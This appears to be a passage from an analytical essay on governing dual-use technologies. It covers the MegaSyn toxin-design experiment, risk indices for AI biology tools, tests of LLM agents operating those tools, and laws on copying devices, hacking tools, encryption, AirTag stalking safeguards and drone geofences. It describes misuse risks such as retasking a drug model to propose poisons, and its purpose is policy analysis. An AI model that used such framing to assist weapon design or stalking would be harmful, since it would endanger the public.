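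One reply to Moodie is that the V-agent story is partly about ease of misuse. If turning an insecticide into a weapon takes a government and a chemical company, then its ease of misuse is low, and we can record that in Tucker's framework without guessing at motives. But this reply is incomplete, because the harm a technology does also depends on how many people want to misuse it. Suppose one in ten attempts to misuse technology A would succeed, compared with one in a hundred for technology B, and each success would do equal harm. A looks ten times as dangerous. But if two groups would attempt A and forty would attempt B, we should expect 0.2 successes with A and 0.4 with B.

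Tucker is probably right that nobody can estimate such numbers well for terrorist groups, which are few and secretive. Intelligence agencies know more about what states want, so leaving out intent is harder to defend for states. In *Dual-use decision making*, the bioethicist Nicholas Evans (2015) makes the related objection that multiplying the size of harms and benefits by their likelihood neglects the social context in which people use science.

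Moodie also found little guidance in the book on what to do after the scoring. It recommends packages of laws, professional codes and informal measures without explaining how to choose among them. It suggests that formal regulation is more likely to be worthwhile when a technology is easier to govern, which is true but of little help to a policymaker. It also gives little attention to countries with weak controls, where someone planning to misuse a technology would presumably prefer to work.

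### When the risky item is information

Sprinkle's review describes how combinatorial chemistry could serve a weapons maker, who would keep the compounds that drug researchers normally discard as too toxic. A decade later, two researchers showed that software posed a similar problem.

MegaSyn is a machine-learning program that proposes new molecules for drug discovery. It normally favours molecules that it predicts will have a useful effect and penalizes those it predicts will be toxic. In 2021 researchers used it to look for toxic molecules instead, and it produced a list of novel toxins. Anderljung and Hazell find it worrying that the change was so simple and that the researchers had built the program from publicly available data and software.

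Turning a predicted molecule into a usable weapon would take much more work. The researchers didn't make any of the molecules, so some of the predictions may have been wrong. An attacker would have to obtain the ingredients, make the substance without being poisoned, keep it stable and get it to the victims. The treaty's criteria reflect this, since lethality alone doesn't qualify a chemical for Schedule 1 if it has never been a weapon. The chemical must also have "other properties" that would enable someone to use it as a weapon, or else meet one of the criteria about its structure or its role as a precursor.

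*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) presents the experiment as an empirical demonstration of AI-enabled biological risk. That description is a bit too strong, because the experiment showed that a program for finding medicines could also suggest poisons, but included no laboratory work.

It is also unclear whether MegaSyn is easier to misuse than to use well. Misuse is easier in one respect, because a poison only has to be toxic, whereas a new drug has to be proven safe and effective through years of trials. But a drug company can openly buy ingredients, hire chemists and test its products, while a poisoner has to do everything in secret. For most people, the need for secrecy probably matters more. A government weapons programme, which has its own chemists and laboratories, might find the list much more useful.

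The Convention applies awkwardly to such a list. The purpose rule would immediately cover any of the new toxins made as a weapon, even though no schedule mentions them. But the list itself isn't a chemical. Compiling it in order to build a weapon would arguably count as developing one, which the treaty forbids, but merely keeping a copy probably wouldn't break the treaty. Thresholds in tonnes are also useless for information, because any number of people can use a single copy.

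Anderljung and Hazell think restrictions on such programs are justified, since chemical attacks can do severe harm and are hard to defend against once someone can carry them out. They suggest letting people use drug-discovery models only through an online service, whose operator could block any molecule above a certain predicted toxicity. Most drug researchers would lose little, because they don't want highly toxic molecules. People who study poisons to treat them would need an exception. The proposal would not stop a capable programmer from building a similar model from the same public data and running it privately.

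### Scoring AI tools for biology

In 2025 RAND Europe, a research institute, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published an index that scores specialized AI tools for biology by their potential for misuse. These tools can, for example, design proteins or predict the properties of a virus. *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria 2026) describes the method. The researchers defined eight categories of tool, found 1,131 tools and narrowed them to 57 of the most advanced. They assessed what each one could contribute to misuse, how mature it was and how easily people could get it, then combined the results into a single score.

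RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* rated 13 of 57 tools "Red", the highest level of concern, and 15 "Amber", which calls for a closer look at each case. The other 29 needed no immediate action. Several of the Red tools can help predict which mutations might let a pandemic virus evade immunity, information that vaccine designers also badly want. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), 61.5 per cent of the high-risk tools, or eight of the 13, were fully open source.

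The 13 Red tools make up nearly a quarter of the 57 scored, but the researchers chose those 57 because they were advanced, so the share can't be applied to biological AI tools in general. The 13 are only about one per cent of the 1,131 tools the researchers found, though nobody scored the rest. The index also doesn't subtract benefits, so it doesn't measure net harm or whether a tool is easier to misuse than to use well. A Red tool could be doing far more good than harm. Zakaria recommends adding cost-benefit analysis in future.

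Moodie's worry about subjective scores applies here too. Outsiders also can't easily check the ratings because, as *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* by Manlangit, Hau Sorensen and colleagues points out, the index does not disclose which tools it covers. The secrecy is understandable, since a public ranking of the most dangerous tools would help anyone looking for one. A more recent scheme, in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), sorts capabilities into tiers by their potential for misuse, accessibility and possible consequences. The paper describes the tiers as a heuristic, not a validated score, and adds that a capability's tier depends on its context. The same capability can support ordinary medical research or contribute to an attack, which is why the Convention has a purpose rule as well as lists.

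Scores of this kind also go out of date quickly. Most of the 57 tools had appeared in the 18 months before the research, and RAND is now building a continuously updated version. Ease of misuse may be changing fastest. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, June 2026) reports tests of seven AI agents built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. The agents could select biological tools and carry out the first steps of operating them. If agents become good at the remaining steps, a user will need much less expertise to run such a tool. That would weaken one of the main reasons for thinking terrorists couldn't use it, although they would still need the hands-on laboratory skill that Tucker's contributors had in mind. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cautions that laboratory evaluations may not capture the full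 difficulty of developing a real weapon.

Few developers of biological AI tools have added safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a survey of 375 such tools in which only 3 per cent had any. Google DeepMind limits its protein-design system AlphaProteo to selected researchers, an example of *managed access*. *Reducing AIxBio Risks*, from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, recommends using managed access more widely, with tighter limits on riskier tools and checks on whether users are legitimate. Managed access resembles the purpose rule, except that the developer has to judge the user's purpose before any harm is done.

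Managed access comes too late for the eight open-source tools in the Red group, because nobody can recall copies that people have already downloaded. Governments can still control what an attacker would need to turn a design into a weapon. A RAND plan from August 2026 includes nine measures against AI-enabled biological attacks, and Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) reports that the measures would disrupt access to materials as well as manage access to information. Controls on materials also burden legitimate laboratories, but they work whether an attacker's design came from an open-source program, a restricted one or a textbook.

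## Copying devices, hacking tools and encryption: judging a tool by its main purpose

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a chemical's legal status depends on what its holder intends to do with it. A company that sells millions of video recorders can't know what each buyer intends, so the law on copying and hacking tools is mostly based on what the tool is for. Judges can infer that purpose from the tool's technical design, how people use it, or how the seller markets it. The weight given to each kind of evidence varies between legal tests, so a tool can pass one test and fail another. The tests below run roughly from the most lenient towards toolmakers to the strictest.

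### The video recorder

In 1976 Universal and Disney sued Sony over the Betamax, an early home video recorder. They argued that people who taped the studios' programmes were infringing copyright, and that Sony was liable for *contributory infringement* because it sold them the recorders. They wanted the courts to stop sales or make Sony build recorders that could not tape copyrighted broadcasts.

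In *Sony Corp. v. Universal City Studios, Inc.* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for Sony by five votes to four, holding that selling copying equipment isn't contributory infringement if the product is "capable of substantial noninfringing uses". The majority borrowed the idea from patent law, under which someone who sells an ordinary product with other uses isn't liable merely because a buyer uses it to infringe a patent.

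The evidence was mostly about how owners used the recorder. Each side had surveyed several hundred of them, and even in the studios' survey, 75.4 per cent used it at least half the time to record a programme and watch it later. The majority of the justices considered this fair use, which doesn't infringe copyright. They also relied on the fact that some broadcasters and sports leagues didn't mind home taping, although the programmes of those who testified made up only about 9 per cent of recordings.

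Because the test depends on what a product is "capable" of, a tool can pass because of uses that hardly anyone has adopted yet. Americans had about 800,000 video recorders at the time of the trial and had bought about 10 million by the time the case reached the Supreme Court, according to Ochoa (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*. Film rental, which the ruling didn't mention, later became a large business. But the test is less clear than it looks, because by Ochoa's count the ruling gives three versions of it in three consecutive sentences. One version refers to a product that is "widely used" for legitimate purposes, which no product could be on its first day on sale.

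### File sharing and the maker's intent

Two decades later, Grokster and StreamCast gave away programs that let people copy files directly from each other's computers. A statistician working for the film studios found that nearly 90 per cent of the files on one network were copyrighted. An appeals court cleared both companies because their software also had lawful uses, such as sharing Shakespeare's plays or music by bands that allowed free copying.

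The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision in *MGM v. Grokster* (2005). The justices held that lawful uses do not protect a company that distributes a device "with the object of promoting its use to infringe copyright".

Evidence of that object came mainly from the companies' marketing and business plans. Both had pursued former users of Napster, an earlier file-sharing service that copyright owners had sued. Neither had tried to filter out infringing files. Both sold advertising, so more copying meant more income. The justices said neither the missing filters nor the advertising income would have been enough alone.

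The justices disagreed about how much lawful use the Betamax test requires. Ruth Bader Ginsburg and two colleagues thought the companies had offered little more than anecdotes as evidence of lawful use. Stephen Breyer and two others replied that roughly 10 per cent of the files seemed to be lawful, about the same as the share of authorised recordings in the Betamax case, and that lawful sharing would probably grow. Neither side knew how often people downloaded the lawful files. Breyer also warned that judges have no special ability to predict what a technology can do. The Court had heard from filtering companies that filters would work and from several computer scientists that they wouldn't.

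### What *Cox v. Sony* changed

In March 2026 Sony was on the other side of the argument. Sony Music and other record companies had sued Cox, an American internet provider, for continuing to serve customers it knew were sharing music illegally. According to the decision, available on FindLaw, the companies' agent sent Cox 163,148 infringement notices in about two years. Cox cut off 32 subscribers for infringement and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury awarded the record companies $1 billion.

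The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim of contributory infringement. Seven justices held that knowing some customers infringe is not enough to prove the necessary intent. A copyright owner must show either that the provider encouraged infringement, as Grokster did, or that the service is "tailored to infringement", meaning that it has no substantial lawful use.

For more than 50 years, appeals courts had also held companies liable if they knew about infringement and materially contributed to it. The new rule seems to end that liability, so evidence about how customers use a service now matters much less. Ochoa objects that Sony had no contact with Betamax buyers after the sale, whereas Cox could cut off a subscriber at any time.

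Justice Sonia Sotomayor agreed that Cox wasn't liable but wanted to keep liability for aiding and abetting. Her example is someone who hands over a gun knowing for certain that the recipient will shoot somebody with it. Cox knew less, because a notice identified an internet connection but not which member of the household had used it.

The result seems reasonable for Cox, because losing internet access is a harsh penalty for a whole household. As a general rule, though, it gives companies little reason to act on misuse they discover after launch. Ochoa expects copyright owners to look for ways around the decision. One is *vicarious liability*, which the decision didn't change and which applies to companies that can control infringers and profit directly from the infringement. The decision covers only copyright, so it doesn't protect anyone from the criminal laws on bugging devices and hacking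 tools.

### Tools for breaking copy protection

Congress gave toolmakers much less room in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998. The Act forbids supplying a tool for getting around copy protection if any one of three things is true:

- It is "primarily designed or produced" for getting around the protection.
- It has "only limited commercially significant purpose or use" apart from that.
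- The supplier markets it for that purpose.

These tests look at design, use and marketing, and a tool has to pass all three. The test of use is much stricter than the Betamax rule. Lawful recordings helped to keep the Betamax legal even though they were a fairly small share of the total, but a program that mainly breaks copy protection isn't legal just because a few people use it for something else.

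The Act also differs in which uses count against a tool. In 2004 the company 321 Studios argued that its DVD-copying software let people back up films they owned. A federal judge in California ruled that this was no defence, because customers had to break the protection to make any copy. On that reading, copying a short clip for a class counts against the software as much as piracy does.

### Bugs and hacking tools

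American law has applied a design test to eavesdropping equipment since 1968. Section 2512 of the federal criminal code bans making, selling or possessing a device if the person knows, or has reason to know, that its design "renders it primarily useful" for secretly intercepting communications.

A Senate report of the time gave the example of a transmitter inside a fake martini olive. The disguise is good evidence of the device's main purpose because it helps a spy but not a journalist who records an interview openly. An ordinary voice recorder could pick up the same conversation and still be legal. In 1971 an appeals court rejected the complaint that the law's wording was too vague, in a ruling that Leagle reproduces. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Scope of 18 U.S.C § 2512 Prohibitions* describes a separate ban on advertising any device for use in secret interception, so a shop can break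 the law by promoting an ordinary recorder for spying on neighbours.

Article 6 of the Budapest Convention, a 2001 treaty on computer crime, generally requires members to make it a crime to produce, sell or possess a device "designed or adapted primarily" for offences such as breaking into a computer. According to the Council of Europe's official commentary, the drafters first considered covering only devices designed exclusively for crime, but feared that prosecutors could almost never prove this. They also rejected covering every device and relying entirely on the user's intent. They expected their compromise to "usually exclude dual-use devices".

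Article 6 also requires a prosecutor to prove that the accused intended someone to use the device for a crime, and it exempts tools for authorised security testing. These safeguards make it harder to convict someone than under section 2512, where having reason to know about the device's design can be enough.

Some national laws go further than the treaty. In Britain it is a crime to supply an article "believing that it is likely to be used" for a computer offence. That wording could worry a researcher who publishes a testing program and expects a few criminals to download it. A 2007 German law caused similar alarm until the country's constitutional court said in 2009 that the law did not cover dual-use tools.

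### The Flipper Zero under each test

The Flipper Zero is a cheap pocket radio tool that can read and imitate many simple signals, including those from some remote controls and key cards. Security professionals use it to test locks and alarms, and hobbyists use it to learn about radio, but a burglar could also use it to try to open somebody else's door.

Copyright law doesn't normally cover opening doors. In 2004 an American appeals court rejected a garage-door company's attempt to use the Digital Millennium Copyright Act against the maker of a rival remote control, because people who opened their own garages weren't infringing copyright. The table therefore assumes that lawmakers had rewritten each test to deal with break-ins, and shows how the gadget would probably fare.

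| Test | As its maker sells it | A shop advertises it to burglars | Someone alters it so that it only opens other people's locks | Most buyers turn out to be burglars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capable of substantial lawful use | Pass | Pass | Fail | Probably pass |
| Intent to promote misuse | Pass | Fail | Probably fail | Pass |
| The three copy-protection tests | Unclear | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Design makes it primarily useful for misuse | Pass | Fail, under the advertising ban | Fail | Unclear |
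| Designed or adapted primarily for crime | Pass | Probably pass | Fail, if the person intends a crime | Pass |

The standard gadget generally passes the tests because its lawful uses are easy to demonstrate. The result under the copy-protection tests is unclear because even when a tester opens a client's lock with permission, they count it as getting around the lock. An advertisement makes the same object illegal under some tests but not others. If most buyers turned out to be burglars, only the copy-protection tests would clearly make the gadget illegal. The intent test would not, even if the maker knew about the burglars, as long as the maker hadn't encouraged them.

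### Canada's plan to ban it

In February 2024, after a national summit on car theft, the Canadian government said it would try to ban devices that thieves use to copy the signals of wireless car keys. The press release named the Flipper Zero, according to Gizmodo's *Canada Moves to Ban the Flipper Zero Over Car Hacking Fears*. The industry minister, François-Philippe Champagne, announced a ban on importing, selling and using "consumer hacking devices". *Canada Moves to Ban Flipper Zero and Possibly Software Defined Radios*, an article on a radio hobbyists' website, warned that the wording might cover general-purpose radios, perhaps even some that can only receive.

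There was little evidence that thieves were using the Flipper Zero to steal cars, and its maker publicly asked Champagne to provide some. An expert told The Logic, a Canadian business publication, that the gangs shipping stolen cars to the Middle East weren't using it. Most modern cars also change the code with each press of the key, so replaying an old signal doesn't open them. The digital-rights group EFF called the device impractical for stealing cars compared with more specialised equipment. A ban would therefore have been badly targeted, because professional thieves already had better equipment and security testers would have lost a useful tool.

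Champagne's office soon told The Logic that the ban would apply only to "illegitimate actors". EFF thought even this would cause trouble for security researchers. A consultant with a contract can easily prove a legitimate purpose, but a student examining the lock on the family car may have no paperwork. In June 2024 Parliament passed a narrower rule that made it a crime to possess or distribute an electronic device for the purpose of stealing a vehicle. Prosecutors have to prove that purpose, so the student is safe, but police can do less about a thief they catch with a device and no other evidence.

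### Encryption as a weapon

Governments have also restricted tools whose main purpose is protection. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. It protects bank payments and private letters, but also hides the plans of criminals and foreign armies. In the early 1990s the United States classed most strong encryption as a munition, so companies needed a licence to export it.

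American companies could fairly easily export products with keys of up to 40 bits, or 40 ones and zeros. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, which computers of the time could search. In 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez found a key in eight days, using spare time on about 120 workstations and a few larger machines. The 128-bit keys in American versions of the same software had 2⁸⁸ times as many possible values, far too many to search.

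The controls were hard to justify once strong encryption was available abroad. The American programmer Phil Zimmermann released a free encryption program called PGP in 1991, and copies quickly spread overseas. In 1994 the State Department allowed the export of a printed book containing encryption code but refused a licence for a disk with the same code. A careful criminal could still get strong encryption, while ordinary foreign customers got the weak version that came with their web browser. The weak version probably helped American intelligence agencies for a while, since most people use whatever software they are given.

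In 1996 President Clinton moved most commercial encryption off the munitions list. For the next two years, companies could export 56-bit products if they promised to develop a way for the authorities to recover keys. In January 2000 the government allowed exports of most products with keys of any length, usually after a single review. The explanatory report to the Budapest Convention, written at about the same time, described encrypting messages as in principle "a legitimate protection of privacy".

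The rules caused harm even after they ended. In 2015 researchers found that many websites and browsers still supported the old export-grade encryption, which left people in the United States and elsewhere open to eavesdropping.

### The 2013 rule on intrusion software

The Wassenaar Arrangement is an agreement among about 40 countries on export controls for weapons and dual-use goods. In December 2013 its members added to the control list systems for creating, delivering or operating "intrusion software", and the technology for developing it. They wanted to stop companies from selling spyware to repressive governments.

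The definition was based mostly on the software's design. It covered software that evades a computer's monitoring or defeats its protections, and then takes data or makes the computer run instructions from outside, whether or not the computer's owner has agreed. That includes spyware, but also the demonstration code a researcher writes to prove that a security flaw is real.

Security researchers objected strongly when the US Commerce Department proposed its version of the rule in 2015. Someone who found a flaw in a foreign company's product might have needed a licence before explaining it to that company, and users would have stayed exposed in the meantime. Google said it might need thousands or even tens of thousands of licences. Hewlett-Packard withdrew its sponsorship of a hacking contest in Tokyo, citing the legal complications. The department abandoned the draft.

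In December 2017 the members of the arrangement exempted technology that people exchange to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to attacks. They also narrowed the software control to focus on the systems that operators use to command spyware. The United States adopted a revised rule in 2021.

The original aim was reasonable, because a few companies sold finished spyware to governments and licensing those sales would have affected very few researchers. In 2016 Italy revoked the general export licence of Hacking Team, one of the best-known sellers. The mistake was to write the controls around a technique that both attackers and defenders use, and to cover the knowledge behind it as well as the product.

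### Weak evidence of purpose

Marketing is good evidence of intent when a seller is careless. StreamCast drafted an advertisement asking Napster users how they would get around the service's new fees. A better-advised company could have given away the same software without writing such an advertisement. In *Grokster Supreme Court Ruling*, a post on his blog, the law professor Eric Goldman doubted that a case with such a ready-made group of infringing customers would come up very often. Banning such advertisements still has some value, because a seller who can't openly tell burglars what a product does will probably reach fewer of them.

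Actual use is harder to disguise, but nobody knows it when a product launches. By the time a court has reliable figures, millions of people may own the product, and the figures may still be a poor guide to later use. If the first owners are mostly enthusiasts, the product's early record could look much better or much worse than its record ten years later.

Design is the only one of the three that a regulator can examine before anybody buys the product. It shows clearly what a microphone inside a fake olive is for, but it is a poor guide to the purpose of a program that tests passwords, because attackers and security professionals need much the same tool. Looking at individual features works better than asking what the whole product is for. A log helps a professional write a report, while a feature that erases all traces of the program's use is more suspicious, though some professionals need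 one to test whether a client would notice a stealthy attack.

Even perfect evidence of a tool's main purpose wouldn't show whether it does more harm than good. Suppose people use a gadget a million times a year, and 1 per cent of those uses are car thefts that would not otherwise have happened. At $20,000 each, the thefts cost $200 million. If the other 990,000 uses are lawful and worth $10 each, the benefits total $9.9 million. The gadget would pass most of these tests because its main purpose is lawful, but it would do about twenty times as much harm as good.

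## Location trackers and stalking: redesign after release

Apple released the AirTag, a $29 tracker about the size of a coin, in April 2021. Apple's *An update on AirTag and unwanted tracking* (2022) describes it as a way to find belongings such as keys and luggage, and condemns using it to follow people. But stalkers began hiding AirTags in other people's cars and bags, and Apple has been changing the product's safeguards ever since.

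### Why a good key finder is a good stalking device

An AirTag has no GPS receiver. When it is away from its owner, it sends out a short Bluetooth signal every two seconds. Any passing iPhone can pick up the signal, work out its own location and upload that location to Apple in encrypted form. The owner can then look it up. *Please Unstalk Me* (Heinrich, Würsching and Hollick, 2024) puts the number of iPhones in this network at close to a billion. Because other people's phones determine and upload the location, the tag can be small and cheap and run for a long time on one battery.

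Trackers that help people find their belongings can also help stalkers find people. *I Tag, You Tag, Everybody Tags!* (2023) reported experiments in which AirTags and Samsung's equivalent could locate half of a victim's movements to within 10 metres after an hour's delay. The trackers were less practical for following somebody in real time, but a stalker could still use the delayed locations to find out where somebody lives.

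Stalkers could already buy GPS trackers before the AirTag, but Gerhardt and Fassl (2025), in *The Hidden Cost of Location Tracking*, point out that these were bulkier, more expensive and harder to use than AirTags, and that buying a dedicated stalking device takes some mental effort. Someone who already has an AirTag on a suitcase doesn't have to buy anything. In Morrow's terms, the AirTag lowered both the cost of stalking and the penalty of conscience.

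An AirTag is not obviously easier to misuse than to use well, since dropping one into someone's coat pocket takes about as much effort as putting it on a keyring. The bigger problem is that the harm falls on the person being tracked, who didn't choose the product or agree to its terms, and may not own anything made by Apple. Most buyers have little reason to pay extra for a tag that protects strangers, so competition improves this kind of safety less than it improves battery life.

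In 2022 Apple called AirTag misuse rare. The company reportedly received more than 40,000 stalking reports between April 2021 and April 2024, about 37 a day (MacRumors, *Apple Faces Dozens of Lawsuits Over AirTag Stalking After Class Action Denied*, 2026). Some of these may have been false alarms, and many victims probably never contacted Apple. In Heinrich and colleagues' survey of 5,253 people, 19 per cent had experienced stalking, and 44 per cent of those had their location tracked, though not necessarily with a Bluetooth tag.

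### Five years of changes

The AirTag had two main safeguards at launch. An iPhone alerted its user to an unknown AirTag that seemed to be travelling with them, and the tag chirped after three days away from its owner. People with Android phones got only the chirp. In December 2021 Apple released an Android app, but users had to suspect they were being tracked and start a scan themselves.

In February 2022 Apple said that people setting up an AirTag would see a warning that tracking people without consent is a crime in many places. It also promised earlier alerts, a louder sound and a way for iPhone users to see the distance and direction to an unknown tag. Google added automatic AirTag alerts to Android in 2023.

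Apple and Google proposed a common standard so that any phone could detect any maker's tags. They launched it a year later, in May 2024, on iPhones with iOS 17.5 and Android phones with version 6.0 or later, according to MacDailyNews' *Apple and Google deliver support for unwanted tracking alerts* (2024).

The current text is Ledvina, Eddinger and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unwanted Location Trackers*. Its main requirements for small trackers are:

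- The tag must signal that it is separated from its owner, normally after 30 minutes apart.
- A separated tag must keep the same Bluetooth address for 24 hours, so that a phone can recognise it as the same tag. Near its owner, it changes address every 15 minutes to protect the owner's privacy.
- After a random period of 8 to 24 hours apart, a tag with a motion detector must make a sound when somebody moves it.
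- Anyone who finds the tag must be able to disable it and see part of the owner's phone number or email address.

Manufacturers don't have to comply. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards, is working on a formal version, but its list of drafts from earlier this year, *Detecting Unwanted Location Trackers*, showed two of the three as expired.

### How well the alerts work

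In *Will our Colleagues Detect the AirTag?*, Gerhardt, Fassl and Krombholz (2024) gave 50 colleagues AirTags to carry for up to two days. All 25 iPhone users received an alert, after a median of 4 hours and at most 24. Only 14 of the 25 Android users did, after a median of 4.5 hours. The phones' software predated the joint standard, so Android may do better now. But the researchers had also checked everyone's settings. Without that check, many participants would have missed the alert because they had turned off Bluetooth or location services for unrelated reasons.

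Most of the alerts came after people got home, when the stalker may already have had their address. The timing is deliberate, because a strange tag that follows someone home is more suspicious than one on the same train. In *Track You* (2023), Shafqat, Gerzon and colleagues found that iPhone alerts took more than eight hours during the day but appeared within ten minutes of arrival at a place the user often visited.

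More recent tests found shorter delays but gaps in coverage. *AirCatch* (Mishra, Noubir and colleagues, 2026) reports that alerts took at least 30 minutes and sometimes more than an hour, and that neither Apple's nor Google's built-in alerts detected tags from Samsung or Tile. The iPad used in the tests ran software from 2022, so the result is weak evidence about Apple's current alerts.

An alert also has to make sense to the person who gets it. In a second experiment, Gerhardt and Fassl's team gave 19 people a disguised AirTag and told them the study was about activity tracking. Many disregarded the warning, which said that an AirTag was moving with them but did not mention stalking. One participant talked of switching off the phone, which would not have stopped the tracking. When the researchers asked participants to find an AirTag in the boot of a car, many struggled to hear it. Cars were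 the most common hiding place in Heinrich and colleagues' survey.

None of these studies measured whether the alerts reduce stalking. The alerts may deter some people from stalking and help some victims find a tag sooner, but only data on stalking itself could show how many.

Sending alerts sooner would also produce more false alarms. Suppose a million people in a city carry phones that can detect tags, and stalkers have hidden tags on 20 of those people. If each phone has a 1 in 1,000 chance per day of mistaking a harmless tag for a stalker's, there will be about 1,000 false alarms a day and at most 20 real ones. When nearly all alerts are false, people will learn to ignore them. Aanjhan Ranganathan, one of Shafqat's co-authors, warns in Northeastern University's *Apple AirTags can track lost suitcase, but slow to alert for stalking* that more sensitive phones might send a notification on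 every bus ride.

One solution is to let people choose how soon they are warned. Heinrich and colleagues' free app, AirGuard, normally warns users only after it has seen a tag in three places over at least an hour, but a user who feels at risk can reduce this to two places and 30 minutes.

### Warning the victim also warns the thief

A phone can't distinguish an unknown tag in a stalking victim's coat from one on a stolen bicycle, because in both cases the tag is moving with someone who isn't its owner. An alert that prompts a victim to look for the tag therefore also prompts a thief to throw it away, and the standard requires that both be able to disable it. Gruber (2022), a technology blogger, concluded that AirTags can't serve both purposes and that Apple had chosen to protect people from tracking.

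Apple's choice seems right. The alerts hardly affect the AirTag's main use, because keys lost in a sofa aren't travelling with anybody. Owners lose some protection against theft, but having a bag stolen is usually a much smaller harm than being found by a violent former partner. The alerts can also prevent some thefts, since thieves have hidden tags on expensive cars to find out where the owners park.

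Tile, an older maker of trackers, tried to address both theft and stalking. In 2023 it introduced an anti-theft mode that hides a tag from the company's own scanning tool. To use it, owners had to prove their identity and agree to a $1 million penalty if convicted of using the tag to stalk someone. This replaces a restriction on the tracker with a threat of punishment, which only works if the victim discovers the tag. Stalkers may also not care much about being identified if they are tracking a partner who already knows who is responsible.

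As with pills redesigned to resist abuse, some determined users will switch to an alternative. A GPS tracker can give a live location, and Bluetooth alerts won't detect it unless its maker adds the necessary signal. But a jealous partner who would have used an AirTag they already had at home may not buy a GPS tracker.

### The lawsuits against Apple

Stalking victims sued Apple in December 2022 in *Hughes v. Apple*. Law & Crime's *Discovery may move forward immediately* reports that Judge Vince Chhabria let claims of negligence and product liability go ahead. In March 2026 he refused to let the plaintiffs represent three nationwide classes of people tracked with AirTags, because state laws differ and each stalking incident has its own facts.

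Victims then began suing individually. MacRumors counted more than 30 lawsuits in May. An Oregon woman sued in September, saying her iPhone never warned her. AppleInsider's *AirTag lawsuit challenges how easily tracking alerts can be disabled* (2026) describes an October suit over alerts that someone had turned off with the phone's passcode. No court has yet decided whether the AirTag's design was defective.

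The plaintiffs' best evidence may be Apple's own documents, which came out in the original case. They describe the safeguards as able to "deter as opposed to prevent" malicious use, and acknowledge that the company should have consulted domestic abuse organisations before shipping the product. Apple can reply that it was the first company to offer automatic alerts, and that no design could prevent every misuse.

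The plaintiffs can make only limited use of Apple's later improvements, because American federal courts generally don't let a plaintiff prove a defect by pointing to changes a company made after the injury. Without this rule, a company that made its product safer would create evidence for everyone the product had already hurt.

### Looking for misuse before launch

Software engineers have written *abuse cases* since the late 1990s. An abuse case describes step by step how someone might try to cause harm with a product, just as an ordinary use case describes how a customer does something useful with it. The designers then look for a step they can block.

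*DULT Threat Model* (Delano, Lowell and Prabhu, 2026) describes scenarios in which abusers use trackers to stalk their partners. Lowell works for the National Network to End Domestic Violence, and the scenarios are composites of real reports, with characters named after fruit. In one, Mango has left an abusive partner, Avocado, and takes care to hide the new address, but Avocado finds it with a tracker planted on one of their children. In another, Lime can't safely install an app that scans for trackers because a controlling partner, Lemon, checks Lime's phone.

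These stories reveal problems that a test of Bluetooth signals would miss. The phone nearest the tag may belong to a child who doesn't understand the alert, and an alert on Lime's phone could itself be dangerous. Delano and colleagues suggest that someone like Lime might benefit from being able to check for recent alerts from another device. They also rate 14 threats by likelihood and impact and list a full remedy for only one. Hardly any of this depended on technical discoveries made after 2021, so an organisation that works with victims could have told Apple much of it before launch.

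Testing with people at risk is harder because an experiment could expose a victim to an abuser. Gerhardt and Fassl's participants were not recruited as stalking victims, and their reactions may differ from those of someone already afraid. Consulting advocates instead is safer, but they mostly know about victims who seek help.

The criminologist Paul Ekblom advises designers to "think thief" by considering both how criminals might steal or damage a product and how they might use it to commit other crimes. He also describes crime prevention as an arms race in which offenders adapt, so a single review before launch isn't enough.

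Good evidence shows that some designs reduce crime. The economists Jan van Ours and Ben Vollaard studied engine immobilisers, which became compulsory in new European cars in 1998. They estimated that the devices cut car theft in the Netherlands by at least 40 per cent, even allowing for thieves who switched to older cars. But an immobiliser places almost no burden on honest drivers, whereas a tracker alert involves a trade-off.

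The evidence for the methods themselves is much weaker. In experiments published in 2009, Andreas Opdahl and Guttorm Sindre asked students to find threats to a system using either misuse cases, which are similar to abuse cases, or attack trees, which are diagrams that break an attacker's goal into steps. The students found more threats with attack trees, so the choice of method matters, but finding more threats doesn't necessarily make a product safer.

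### DJI removes its flight limits

The Chinese company DJI, the world's largest maker of consumer drones, instead loosened a safeguard after release. From 2013 its geofences had kept drones out of certain restricted areas, such as those around major airports. In January 2025 DJI replaced these blocks in the United States with warnings that a pilot can dismiss. It had already made a similar change in several European countries.

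DJI argued that American regulators had never required the blocks and that pilots are responsible for their flights. The blocks had also delayed people with permission to fly, including emergency services. Most drones must now broadcast their identity and location under a rule called Remote ID, which helps the authorities find offenders.

Brendan Schulman, DJI's former head of policy, objected that the change could have an enormous effect, especially on pilots who know little about airspace rules. The timing also looked bad, because a few days earlier a small drone had hit a firefighting plane over Los Angeles and put it out of service.

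DJI's argument is strongest for deliberate misuse. A determined attacker could fly a home-made drone with no limits, so the blocks mostly stopped careless pilots, whose mistakes don't count as misuse. But careless pilots can bring down an aircraft, and fines do little to deter someone who doesn't know the rules. DJI could have kept the blocks and let emergency services unlock them faster.

Apple and DJI both now rely on warnings. Apple warns the person in danger, who has a strong reason to act, while DJI warns the drone's pilot but not the passengers in a nearby plane.

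## Image generators and apps that undress people in photographs

Most people use an AirTag to find their keys, so Apple had good reason to keep selling it while improving the safeguards. Good uses are much harder to find for a *nudifier*, an app or website that turns a photograph of a clothed person into a realistic fake nude. General image models, which can draw almost anything a user describes, can often produce the same picture, but a great many people use them legitimately. A government can therefore ban nudifiers without losing much legitimate use, but to restrict general models it has to decide how much to give up.

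### From skilled editing to one click

Long before AI, people made fake nudes in editing programs such as Photoshop, but making a convincing one took time and skill. Early deepfake tools, which put one person's face on another's body, still required a lot of technical expertise, according to *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of nudification on the message board 4chan.

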